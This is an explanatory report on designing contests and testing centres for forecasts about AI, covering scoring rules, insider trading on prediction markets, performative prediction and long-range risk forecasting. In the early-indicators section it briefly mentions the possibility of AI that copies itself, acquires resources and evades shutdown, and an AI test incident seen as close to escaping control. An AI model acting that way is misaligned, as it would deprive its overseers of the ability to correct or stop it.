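Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can always make honesty the uniquely best strategy if it chooses its winner without any element of chance. Their remedy is a lottery in which better scores bring better odds. With n entrants and one question, entrant i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n)(Sᵢ − S̄)

Here Sᵢ is one minus the entrant's Brier score, and S̄ is the average of the same quantity for everyone else. As with Metaculus's Peer score, an entrant's own report doesn't affect the average she is compared with, so honesty gives her the best chance. For Anna, the two systems compare as follows:

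| Anna's report | Chance of winning if the best score wins | Chance of winning the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |

With several questions, the organisers average these probabilities and hold one draw.

The drawback is that luck almost entirely determines who wins. With n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants has at most a 2% chance. If the prize is $10,000, an average entrant can expect $100, with a standard deviation of about $995. In ForecastBench's 2024 round, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score 0.025 better than the public's. A lead of that size over the other entrants would add only $2.50 to an entrant's expected winnings.

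Organisers could instead pay each entrant $100 × (1 + Sᵢ − S̄). This also costs $10,000 and gives the same expected rewards with much less variance. MacKay adds that a forecaster's bonus must be proportional to the score, because a bonus for passing a threshold would reintroduce the distortion. Witkowski and colleagues defend single prizes because one large prize attracts more publicity and is easier to pay than many small ones.

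Their second mechanism holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as questions are added, but slowly. By Frongillo and colleagues' formula, about 444,000 questions are enough to give a 95% chance of picking, from 100 entrants, someone whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best. Choosing the highest scorer would take about 1,500 questions for the same guarantee if everyone reported honestly. Both figures are upper bounds on the number needed, but no AI tournament has close to 444,000 questions.

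Frongillo and colleagues therefore propose a compromise in which an entrant's chance of winning changes smoothly with their total score. Entrants may still gain by reporting forecasts that differ slightly from their beliefs, but never by reporting ones that differ greatly. The competition needs about as many questions as it would if everyone reported honestly. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) applies this weaker standard of honesty to correlated questions, which are the usual kind in AI.

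The lottery also conflicts with using the log score for rare events. Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no contest in which honesty is strictly the best strategy can reliably favour the more accurate forecasters when the score is unbounded, as the log score is. Testers could limit the worst log score by setting a minimum probability, but rescaling the scores to fit the lottery would make the differences in forecasters' odds of winning even smaller.

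A top place on a leaderboard is itself a prize, so abolishing prizes does not remove the problem. The Good Judgment Project gave its top 2% of forecasters the title of superforecaster, and AI companies can advertise a first place. A testing centre can reduce the problem by publishing scores with their uncertainty and grouping entrants that the data cannot separate, rather than announcing a winner.

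### Why people stay out

A well-known expert has little to gain from a public forecasting test. Readers already assume she understands the subject, so a good score adds little to her reputation, while a poor one could damage it for years. An unknown entrant has more to gain and less to lose. Open contests will therefore tend to attract people who want to build a reputation, and may lack the experts whom governments consult.

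A centre could check experts' identities privately and let them enter forecasts under fixed pseudonyms. Each expert would build up a record and could decide later whether to reveal their name. Mainly those with good records would do so, so the centre should always publish the results of the whole group, including those who stay anonymous.

Forecasting regularly also takes work, and nearly a fifth of LEAP's experts did not answer its second wave. If tired entrants skip the questions that need the most research, their average scores will cover only the easier ones. The centre can fill in a missing answer with the reference forecast, which gives the entrant a skill score of zero on that question.

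People who leave can distort the results more. Suppose 80 equally skilled forecasters enter, and the lower-scoring half drops out after each of three rounds. The ten who remain will have finished in the top half every time by luck, but their records will look like evidence of skill. The centre should therefore keep entrants who leave in its published results. A flat fee for completing each round would probably increase participation more than a prize would, because most entrants know they are unlikely to win.

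### Insider knowledge

Staff at an AI company may know a benchmark result weeks before the public. Suppose the best outside forecast on each of ten questions is 60%, six of the events happen, and an employee who has seen the results gives the correct answer 99% each time. Her total log score is 6.6 higher, which corresponds to odds of about 760 to 1 in her favor. Her forecasts would be useful to anyone who needs a good probability, but they are not blind and don't measure how well she can forecast results she has not seen.

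The simplest protection against inside knowledge is to lock forecasts before anyone has trained the model, when nobody can know its score. For questions that resolve sooner, a centre can ask entrants to name their employers and say whether they have seen relevant results. It can then score anyone who has seen results in a separate group, though some entrants will lie, particularly if money is at stake.

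Much more money is at stake in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. In the clearest AI case, OpenAI dismissed a worker who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. Wired also reported that 13 new accounts had bet $309,486 before the company launched its web browser in October 2025. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports suspicious bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video model Sora. The pattern suggests leaks but does not prove who placed the bets.

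The best-documented case of alleged insider trading on a prediction market by an AI company's employee involved search rankings, not AI. In May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged the Google software engineer Michele Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he had seen Google's confidential rankings of the most-searched people of 2025, and that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, 2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, sued him on the same day and is seeking repayment, penalties and a trading ban (Mondo Visione, *CFTC Charges Google Employee With Insider Trading In Search Result-Related Event Contracts*, 2026). In September, his lawyers asked the court to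 dismiss the criminal charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

The case matters for AI because the same access could reveal benchmark scores or release dates. A Google spokesperson told Broadband Breakfast that the tool Spagnuolo used was "available to all employees" (*Google Employee Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket*). Companies therefore rely heavily on rules. OpenAI forbids staff to use confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets, and Google called such bets a serious breach of its policies. In November 2026, AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* reported that Apple had set out its restrictions in a filing.

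The exchanges have also begun to act against some traders. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) describes the referrals and a separate charge against a soldier accused of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro.

### The case for and against markets

A market gives people a reason to correct a bad probability, and its price can change within minutes. Confident traders can stake more, so the price depends less on people who have hardly thought about the question. Gizmodo reports that Polymarket and Kalshi, the two main exchanges, have courted people with inside information because their bets act as a "signal". Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues in Stephanie (2026), *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*, that transparent trading helps to expose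 wrongdoing. Transparency made the 13 new accounts visible but did not identify their owners.

Insiders win money from outsiders, who may stop trading once they realise it. An employee who can delay a product release could also bet on a delay and then cause it. For a testing centre, the main objection is that a market price can't be attributed to any particular forecaster. If the price turns out to be accurate, testers can't tell whether that came from a good method, a leak or one rich trader.

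Prices are also unreliable for distant, unlikely events. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI disaster happens within nine years, and the true probability is 2%. A trader who bets against it can expect to receive 98 cents, on average, after nine years. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, that is worth only 69 cents today, so she has no reason to bet against the disaster until the contract's price passes 31 cents. The price could stay at 25 cents, more than twelve times too high, because traders would earn more elsewhere than by correcting it. Exchanges can reduce this bias by paying interest on the money that traders lock up.

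A centre can use market prices as reference forecasts on short-term questions if it records the prices before anyone could know the result. It should not rank traders' profits beside other entrants' scores.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A warning about AI may prompt a safeguard, and a published forecast of a benchmark score may become a target for developers. Researchers call this performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as a situation where making a prediction can change reality. The paper relates it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. In some fields, the purpose of a prediction is to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it.

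Let q(p) be the probability of an AI accident if a centre publishes the forecast p. Suppose that

q(p) = 0.30 − 0.5p

because companies take more care when the published risk is higher. Without a forecast, the risk is 30%. If the centre publishes 30%, the risk falls to 15% and the forecast looks twice too high, although it was right about what would have happened in silence. Only a forecast of 20% matches the risk that it produces.

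The economist Oskar Morgenstern believed that economic forecasts were invalid because people's reactions to them change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts the later reply that some forecast will still be right after people react to it, as long as the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. That condition fails if, for example, companies act only when the forecast reaches 25%, and the risk then falls from 30% to 5%. Any forecast below 25% would be too low and any other would be too high, so no published forecast could be right.

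Proper scoring also stops working. In the first example, the expected Brier score for publishing p is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)² = 0.30 − 1.1p + 2p²

which is lowest at p = 27.5%, not at 20%. The forecaster gains by overstating the danger, because this makes the accident rarer and the outcome easier to predict. Here the distortion happens to make people safer. If alarm attracted copycats instead, a forecaster might gain by making an attack more likely. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible despite such feedback, but shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

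Sealing forecasts until the outcomes are known prevents them from influencing those outcomes, but it also prevents anyone from acting on a warning. A centre could measure the influence of publication by sealing a random half of its forecasts and publishing the rest. This follows *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), which treats releasing a prediction as an intervention with causal effects. If publication reduced the share of forecast events that happened from 30% to 20%, about 290 independent questions in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most questions about benchmarks probably don't need this test, since companies already have strong commercial reasons to raise their scores. A centre should not withhold a credible warning of a serious risk for the sake of the experiment.

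### Conditional questions

A forecaster who expects a warning to produce a new law can give two probabilities of a serious accident, one if the law passes and one if it fails. The centre scores the forecast whose condition came true and voids the other. If the warning leads to the law, the forecaster is judged on the risk under the law and is not penalised for having prompted it.

People will want to read the difference between the two answers as the effect of the law, which is usually a mistake. Suppose half of all years are dangerous and half are calm. Parliament passes the law in 80% of dangerous years but only 20% of calm ones, and the law halves the risk in both:

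| | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous year | 20% | 10% |
| Calm year | 4% | 2% |
| Correct conditional forecast | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| If a coin toss decided on the law | 12% | 6% |

Even perfectly honest and accurate forecasts make the law look harmful, because it is more likely to pass in a dangerous year. Asking separate questions for dangerous and calm years would solve the problem in this example, but in practice nobody can list everything that influences a parliament. Random assignment solves the problem, though nobody will assign national laws at random. A company could, however, choose at random which customers receive a new safeguard first, and forecasters could predict the incident rates of both groups.

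Voiding also gives forecasters an opportunity to lie. A forecaster who wants the law can say that the risk without it is 90%. If parliament believes the forecast and passes the law, the centre never scores that forecast. In theory, decision-makers could remove this incentive by choosing the less favoured option at random 5% of the time, if the centre multiplied the scores in those cases by 20. This could work for small decisions inside a company. For large public decisions, the centre should treat conditional forecasts as opinions about what will accompany a policy, not as measurements of its effect.

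### Who pays, who asks and who can withdraw

The W. M. Keck Foundation, which paid for the start of CSEP, had no earthquake model to promote. Money for testing AI forecasts is likely to come from AI companies, governments or foundations with strong views on AI risk, and each would prefer some results to others. A mix of funders helps. So does committing money for the whole test at the start, because a funder who renews a grant every year can end the test if it dislikes the results.

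The choice of questions can decide the result even if the scoring is perfect. In the 2022 tournament, expecting faster technical progress helped the experts on AI benchmarks but hurt them on climate technology. Someone who wanted to make forecasters who expect fast progress look good could ask more questions about AI benchmarks. A centre can limit this by inviting rival groups to submit questions and drawing the final set at random from the pool.

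The rules must also prevent entrants from withdrawing forecasts. Suppose a company gives 50 possible incidents a 20% chance each, and ten occur. If it can withdraw five of those ten forecasts, only five of the remaining 45 incidents, or 11%, will have occurred, and the company will seem to have exaggerated its risks. RELM kept a faulty forecast in the original competition even after its makers had corrected it.

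An AI company has reasons to refuse external scoring of its risk forecasts. If it honestly gives each of 20 products a 5% chance of a serious incident, and the risks are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one product will have an incident. After an incident, journalists would report that the company had foreseen the danger and gone ahead, and a victim's lawyers could use the forecast as evidence. Stating 0.5% instead of 5% would be dishonest but less embarrassing on the day of publication. Detailed forecasts might also reveal product plans to competitors.

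A company might agree to have its forecasts scored because its assurances are worth little without a track record. Regulators, insurers and large customers have no good way to tell whether a company that puts a risk at 1% has estimated it carefully, and a few years of scored forecasts about smaller incidents would give them some evidence. But if scoring is voluntary, the companies with the worst forecasts can stay out. Regulators or insurers could require every company to answer the same questions about its own products and its competitors', which would also show whether a company is more optimistic about its own products than its competitors are. The centre could keep the answers sealed until the outcomes are known, although a court might still order their release earlier.

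## Forecasting catastrophes that cannot be scored in time

Some of the most important AI forecasts concern events that can happen only once and may be decades away. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Survival to 2101 would be weak evidence for the superforecasters, since their forecast made it only about 1.03 times as likely as the experts' did (0.9962/0.97). Extinction caused by AI would be stronger evidence for the experts, whose forecast made it about 8 times as likely, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

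Proper scoring rules also no longer give forecasters an incentive to report their true beliefs when the event is human extinction. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability p of extinction by the end of the century and is promised a reward then that depends on her Brier score. She can collect it only if extinction has not happened, in which case her penalty is p², so her best answer is zero whatever she believes.

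### Extrapolating from small events

Seismologists face a milder version of this problem, since CSEP's experiments contained too few large earthquakes to test forecasts of them directly. But they can extrapolate from small earthquakes with the Gutenberg–Richter law:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in a region over some period. The constant a depends on how active the region is, and b, which is usually close to 1, sets how quickly the numbers fall. If b is exactly 1, each whole step in magnitude divides the number by ten. The Californian testing region had 71 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more from 2006 to 2020, which implies the following:

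| Magnitude at least | Expected number in 15 years | Average time between earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.95 | 71 (observed) | 11 weeks |
| 5.95 | 7.1 | 2.1 years |
| 6.95 | 0.71 | 21 years |
| 7.95 | 0.071 | 211 years |

Two earthquakes above magnitude 6.95 occurred, El Mayor–Cucapah and Ridgecrest. The expected number was 0.71, which gives about a 16% chance of two or more, so the result is compatible with the law.

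The accuracy of the extrapolation depends on the estimate of b, whose standard error is roughly b/√n for n earthquakes. With 71 earthquakes, the true rate at magnitude 7.95 could be about five times higher or lower than the table shows. The law implies about 7,100 earthquakes above magnitude 2.95 over the same period, and using those would reduce the uncertainty to about 30%, even though the extrapolation is longer. The law also can't hold at every magnitude. It predicts a magnitude 9.95 earthquake in California every 21,000 years, but nobody has recorded one that large anywhere, so seismologists set an upper limit from geological evidence.

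Nobody has found a comparable relation between minor and catastrophic AI incidents. One obstacle is that records of minor incidents can be incomplete. Suppose that 1,000 incidents a year cause losses of at least $1 million and one causes at least $1 billion. If the same pattern continued, a loss of at least $1 trillion would occur once in 1,000 years. But if the press reports only a tenth of the smaller incidents, a register based on press reports will list 100 of them along with the one billion-dollar incident. Extrapolating from the register would then predict a trillion-dollar loss once in 100 years, ten times as often as the complete data would.

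The extrapolation also assumes that small and large events have the same cause, so a complete record would not be enough. A large earthquake is probably a small one that kept going. Most AI incidents so far, such as a chatbot's false statement or a driverless car's collision, don't seem to be early stages of a catastrophe in which AI systems escape human control. The UK AI Security Institute's test incident of July 2026 was arguably closer to one, but it caused no known losses, so a scale based on damage would put it at zero. AI systems also change every few months, whereas the faults under California stay much the same.

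Without such a law, forecasters have to judge very small probabilities directly, and their answers may depend on how the question is asked. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a survey in the full tournament report, in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. Another reader suspected that examples of very unlikely events had influenced respondents more than the format. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters. That is plausible, but even a hundredth of the effect would be larger than the gap between those two groups.

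*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that a single probability is often the wrong tool because the uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance. Its example is a die with a star on one known face and possibly on three others, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. A range reflects what the forecaster doesn't know better than a single number does, but it is harder to score. Someone who answers "between 0% and 100%" can never be wrong, and the usual proper scoring rules need one number.

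### Trusting people with good short-term records

A simple substitute for scoring long-term forecasts is to trust the forecasters who have been most accurate on questions that have already resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

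With 169 participants, a correlation near zero has a 95% interval of about ±0.15, so a strong relationship is unlikely. There could still be a moderate one, because luck in the accuracy scores pulls any measured correlation towards zero. Separating consistently good forecasters from lucky ones takes about 100 different questions, according to *the forecasting proficiency test*, a newsletter post by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project.

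More questions may not help much if people who disagree about the long term expect the same things in the short term. Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters in the tournament often agreed about near-term AI developments but disagreed about extinction. Two people who give the same short-term forecasts get the same score, even if their forecasts for 2100 differ widely.

There is also little evidence about how far ahead people can forecast well. Most research covers geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which experts' 25-year forecasts beat simple base rates on some questions, but were much less accurate than their forecasts over two years or less. The tournament's questions for 2030 will show whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views on extinction from those who do not.

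### Predicting what another skilled group will say

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into two teams that cannot communicate. Each forecaster is paid according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she thinks the other team will work hard and judge well, her best guess at its median should be the same as her best guess at the truth.

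In their model, a forecaster chooses her forecast f and her effort e to maximize

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here θ is the true value, f̄ is the other forecasters' average and C(e) is the cost of effort. The weight α shows how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she expects the truth to be and what she expects the others to say:

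f = [α E(θ) + π E(f̄)] / (α + π)

If everyone's evidence is unbiased, the two expectations are equal, so she reports what she believes. A larger prize then gives her a reason to gather better evidence, even though nobody will ever observe θ.

If both teams rely on the same mistaken assumption, their forecasts agree and they are paid well, so the error doesn't lower either team's score. A forecaster who notices the mistake has a reason to hide it. Suppose she believes a risk is 10%, expects the other team to say 1%, and cares three times as much about winning the prize as about being accurate. Her best answer is (10% + 3 × 1%)/4, or 3.25%.

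Karger and colleagues recognise this problem but reply that it is a mistake to expect bias from a team with an excellent record. That is reasonable for elections or oil prices. But superforecasters earned their record on questions unlike AI extinction, and they have underestimated AI progress on several questions that have resolved.

Private information can also go unused, because a forecaster gains nothing from knowing something that the other team doesn't. The proposed solution is large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But large teams would not help with confidential results at an AI company, which might be unavailable to everyone on the other team.

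Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. They answered ten questions about 30 June, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. Prizes went to the people whose answers were closest to the real outcomes in the first group, to those whose answers were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters in the second, and to people drawn at random in the third.

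| Basis for prizes | Median error on central forecasts | Median error on all five quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The errors are in standard deviations relative to the random-draw group's average, and lower is better. Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on the central forecasts (p = 0.40) and slightly worse on the quantiles (p = 0.03). The quantile result means little, because the researchers scored the quantiles by summing their squared distances from the outcome. Forecasters do best on that measure by giving the same number for all five quantiles, whereas the quantile score described earlier would have rewarded honest ranges.

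The experiment shows that people will make a real effort to predict a good panel's answers. It could not show whether the panel would be good on a question with no past data, since all ten questions had plenty of it.

In a second study, closer to the intended use, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated in August 2020 how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But their pooled median forecast for that year was 280,000 deaths without any new policy, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams may have been right to agree about the policies, but their agreement did not prevent a large error about the epidemic itself. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants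 said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in the 2022 tournament, the participants who were best at predicting each other's answers gave lower estimates of every extinction risk, while accuracy on real outcomes had no clear relationship with those estimates. Whose estimates seem most credible therefore depends on which of these two substitutes for direct scoring is used. The first result may simply reflect that people with typical views find it easier to predict typical answers.

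In a later paper, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for these risks but say the gains may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead. They argue that even then, the expected number of lives saved would be massive.

### Peer prediction

Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that score people's answers against other people's. One of the best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each panellist answers a question and also estimates how many others will give each answer. Answers that are more common than the panel predicted earn a bonus.

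Suppose a panel is asked whether the risk of an AI catastrophe this century exceeds 5%. If 30% say yes, but the panel predicted on average that 20% would, everyone who said yes gets a bonus of ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and everyone who said no gets ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. People who hold a view will usually expect it to be more common than others realise, so they expect the highest bonus from stating it honestly. The proof requires a large panel whose members start from the same assumptions and differ only in the evidence they have seen, but people who disagree about AI risk often start from different assumptions.

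Karger and colleagues cite a study in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest. But most people who estimate AI risk are probably honest already, and a panel of honest people can still give inaccurate estimates.

Prelec and two colleagues later used the same two questions to look for the truth instead. Their method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it. Many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect others to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect most people to say Philadelphia, so Harrisburg gets a larger share of the answers than people predicted. The method can correct a majority's mistake when an informed minority understands why the majority is wrong. It would help less with AI risk, where each side thinks it understands the other's mistake. If everyone predicts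 the split correctly, no answer is more popular than expected.

Proxy scoring serves only to identify good forecasters before their questions resolve. Testers compare each person's forecasts with a stand-in for the outcome, such as the group's average forecast. On ordinary questions, they can later check whether the forecasters who scored well were accurate. They can never check this on questions about extinction, and someone who is right when the group is wrong will look like a poor forecaster.

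### Early indicators

The remaining approach is to find events that will happen soon and should change people's long-term forecasts. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration with 22 people, in which opponents work together to identify what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists, recruited largely through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

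Rosenberg and colleagues selected people who disagreed about the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of this happening by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Because participants were selected for their disagreement, the size of the gap doesn't show how widely experts in general are divided.

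Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. A participant suggested that the two sides multiplied different things. Sceptics listed the steps that would lead to extinction, and five steps with a 25% chance each give a 0.1% chance of extinction. Concerned participants listed what humanity would need to get right, and three conditions with a 93% chance each leave a 20% chance of failure. Neither calculation is wrong in itself, and the result depends mainly on which outcome a person treats as the default.

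One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned side needs longer arguments because it predicts a break with history. Another agreed, but thought a long argument was probably weak if it failed to persuade people with good predictive records. This objection has some force, but it depends on people with good short-term records also forecasting well as far ahead as 2100, which the tournament didn't show.

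The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for early indicators and made forecasts on the most promising ones. The table shows six questions that at least one side found informative, all about what will happen by 2030. The last two columns give each side's median forecast of an existential catastrophe if the answer is yes.

| Question | Chance of yes: concerned | Chance of yes: sceptics | Risk if yes: concerned | Risk if yes: sceptics |
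|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to making AI safe | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
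| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |

The most informative question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Such questions are weak indicators because they leave open what would persuade those people. Several familiar topics, including faster US economic growth and a law requiring tests of AI systems before release, made no difference to the median person on either side.

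The METR question was the best at bringing the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with one pair of participants:

| | Risk now | Chance of the finding | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Sceptic | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

The gap between them is 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to 30.3 points if the answer were yes and shrink to 19.2 if it were no. Weighting these by a compromise probability of 22.2% for yes gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, apparently because they measured the reduction on a logarithmic scale. By either figure, the best question they found would remove only about 5% of the disagreement.

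The reduction is small because a consistent forecaster's present estimate is already the average of her possible future ones. If both participants gave the METR finding the same probability, the expected gap would therefore stay at 22.7 points. An indicator can be expected to narrow a disagreement only if the two sides forecast the indicator differently, and people who disagree about extinction often agree about the next few years.

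The same calculation can show that a question will push people further apart. In another pair, the concerned participant put the risk at 30%, falling to 15% if the safety researchers halved their estimates and rising to 33.8% if they didn't. The sceptic gave the halving a 1% chance and would stay near zero either way. The compromise probability of a halving is about 5%, so the expected gap grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

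All these figures depend on people knowing how they would react to future events, which is doubtful. The organisers asked participants what they would estimate the risk to be after two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. The median answer among concerned participants was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% when the organisers asked again and recommended spending an hour. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to change their views very little, yet three of the six who lowered their estimates during the project cited governments' and the public's growing attention to AI.

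The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published resolutions for any of these questions by early December 2026. Two of them depend on what superforecasters say in 2030, so they cannot resolve earlier. The AI Security Institute's incident would not settle the METR question, which requires an evaluator to conclude that AI has all three abilities.

One of the less informative questions was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The answer is probably yes, since AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. The concerned side had given a yes a 10% chance, and the sceptics 20%. If the answer was yes, the median concerned participant expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and the median sceptic at 0.12%. These were also the two sides' figures when the project ended in 2023.

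## What a testing centre for AI forecasts would consist of

A testing centre could score forecasts of benchmark results, incident counts and company decisions within months, though nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time for the score to be useful. As of December 2026, no organisation runs such a centre for AI forecasts in general, but several run parts of one. The RAND Corporation's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the field's infrastructure "immature" and recommends that institutions independent of the AI companies test the most influential forecasting models. The more detailed design below is inferred from the experience of earthquake, epidemic and AI forecasters, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

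### The parts in working order

| Part | Job | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry | Records who forecast what, and when | In part: each platform records its own entrants |
| Forecast classes | Group questions that share a format, lock dates and a score | In part: formats differ between platforms |
| Reference forecasts | Show what a simple method would have said | In part: market prices exist for some questions, locked trend forecasts for few |
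| Outcome board | Settles outcomes and pays for missing measurements | Missing |
| Automatic scoring | Applies the agreed formula without discretion | Exists: ForecastBench scores its entrants every night |
| Permanent archive | Keeps forecasts, outcomes and software for reanalysis | In part: complete for some earthquake and COVID-19 forecasts |
| Schedule of reports | Commits the centre to publishing good and bad results | In part: Metaculus reports on its bot tournaments |

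People can already register yearly forecasts through AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* and its successor. But in the 2025 survey, AI Digest kept answers private by default and promised to share only summary statistics or anonymised data, so outsiders could not check whether a particular person's forecast had changed. A central registry would store each forecast with its author, the time of submission and the exact version of the question.

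In a forecast class, every entrant fills in the same form for the same period, as in RELM's five-year tables or CSEP's daily ones. Entrants also need to define terms the same way. In *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, Terraform and Goldhaber proposed a shared dictionary of AI terms and published 76 questions about AI progress with detailed resolution conditions. A centre could start with the questions that are still open. It would then calculate its reference forecasts by a published formula and lock them before seeing any entries.

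The outcome board is the largest gap. Terraform and Goldhaber also proposed a council of AI researchers to resolve difficult questions, but no such body appears to settle questions for several platforms today. A board would need a budget for measurements as well as good judges. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited public records on 62 AI systems and found that 52 of the 71 substantive measurements (73%) came from a single METR programme. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis, so the share in the whole literature may differ. But if a centre drew its questions from these records, a fault in METR's tasks could affect most of its results at once.

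Costa also compared the time horizons of seven models measured on both the old and new versions of METR's task set. A doubling on the old version corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 2.6, so no constant correction can convert old scores into new ones. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 models measured on both versions. The board should therefore keep a fixed panel of older models and pay evaluators to rerun them whenever a benchmark changes.

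A centre could archive its forecasts as CSEP did. Serafini and colleagues put the Californian daily forecasts on Zenodo, a public research repository, so the data no longer depend on the centre that produced them. CSEP's reporting is a worse model, because the full evaluation of those forecasts appeared eight years after the last forecast. An AI centre should publish scores every quarter and a full analysis every year, on dates it announces before the first forecast.

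### CASP: outcomes that exist but nobody has published

Seismologists have to wait for earthquakes to test their forecasts, but biologists can test predictions of protein shapes on structures that laboratories have already worked out and not yet made public. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has done this every two years since 1994. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure. Laboratories tell the organisers about their unpublished structures, and the organisers release only the sequences, i.e., the order of each molecule's building blocks. Research groups submit predicted three-dimensional shapes, and independent assessors compare them with the real ones without knowing who made which prediction.

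In the 2024 round, 110 groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets, as Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. The contest's most important result came in 2020, when the AI system AlphaFold2 largely solved the problem for single proteins. The median of the best scores that year was above 90, where 100 means complete agreement with the experiment. Scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, probably because errors in the experiments now limit the scores.

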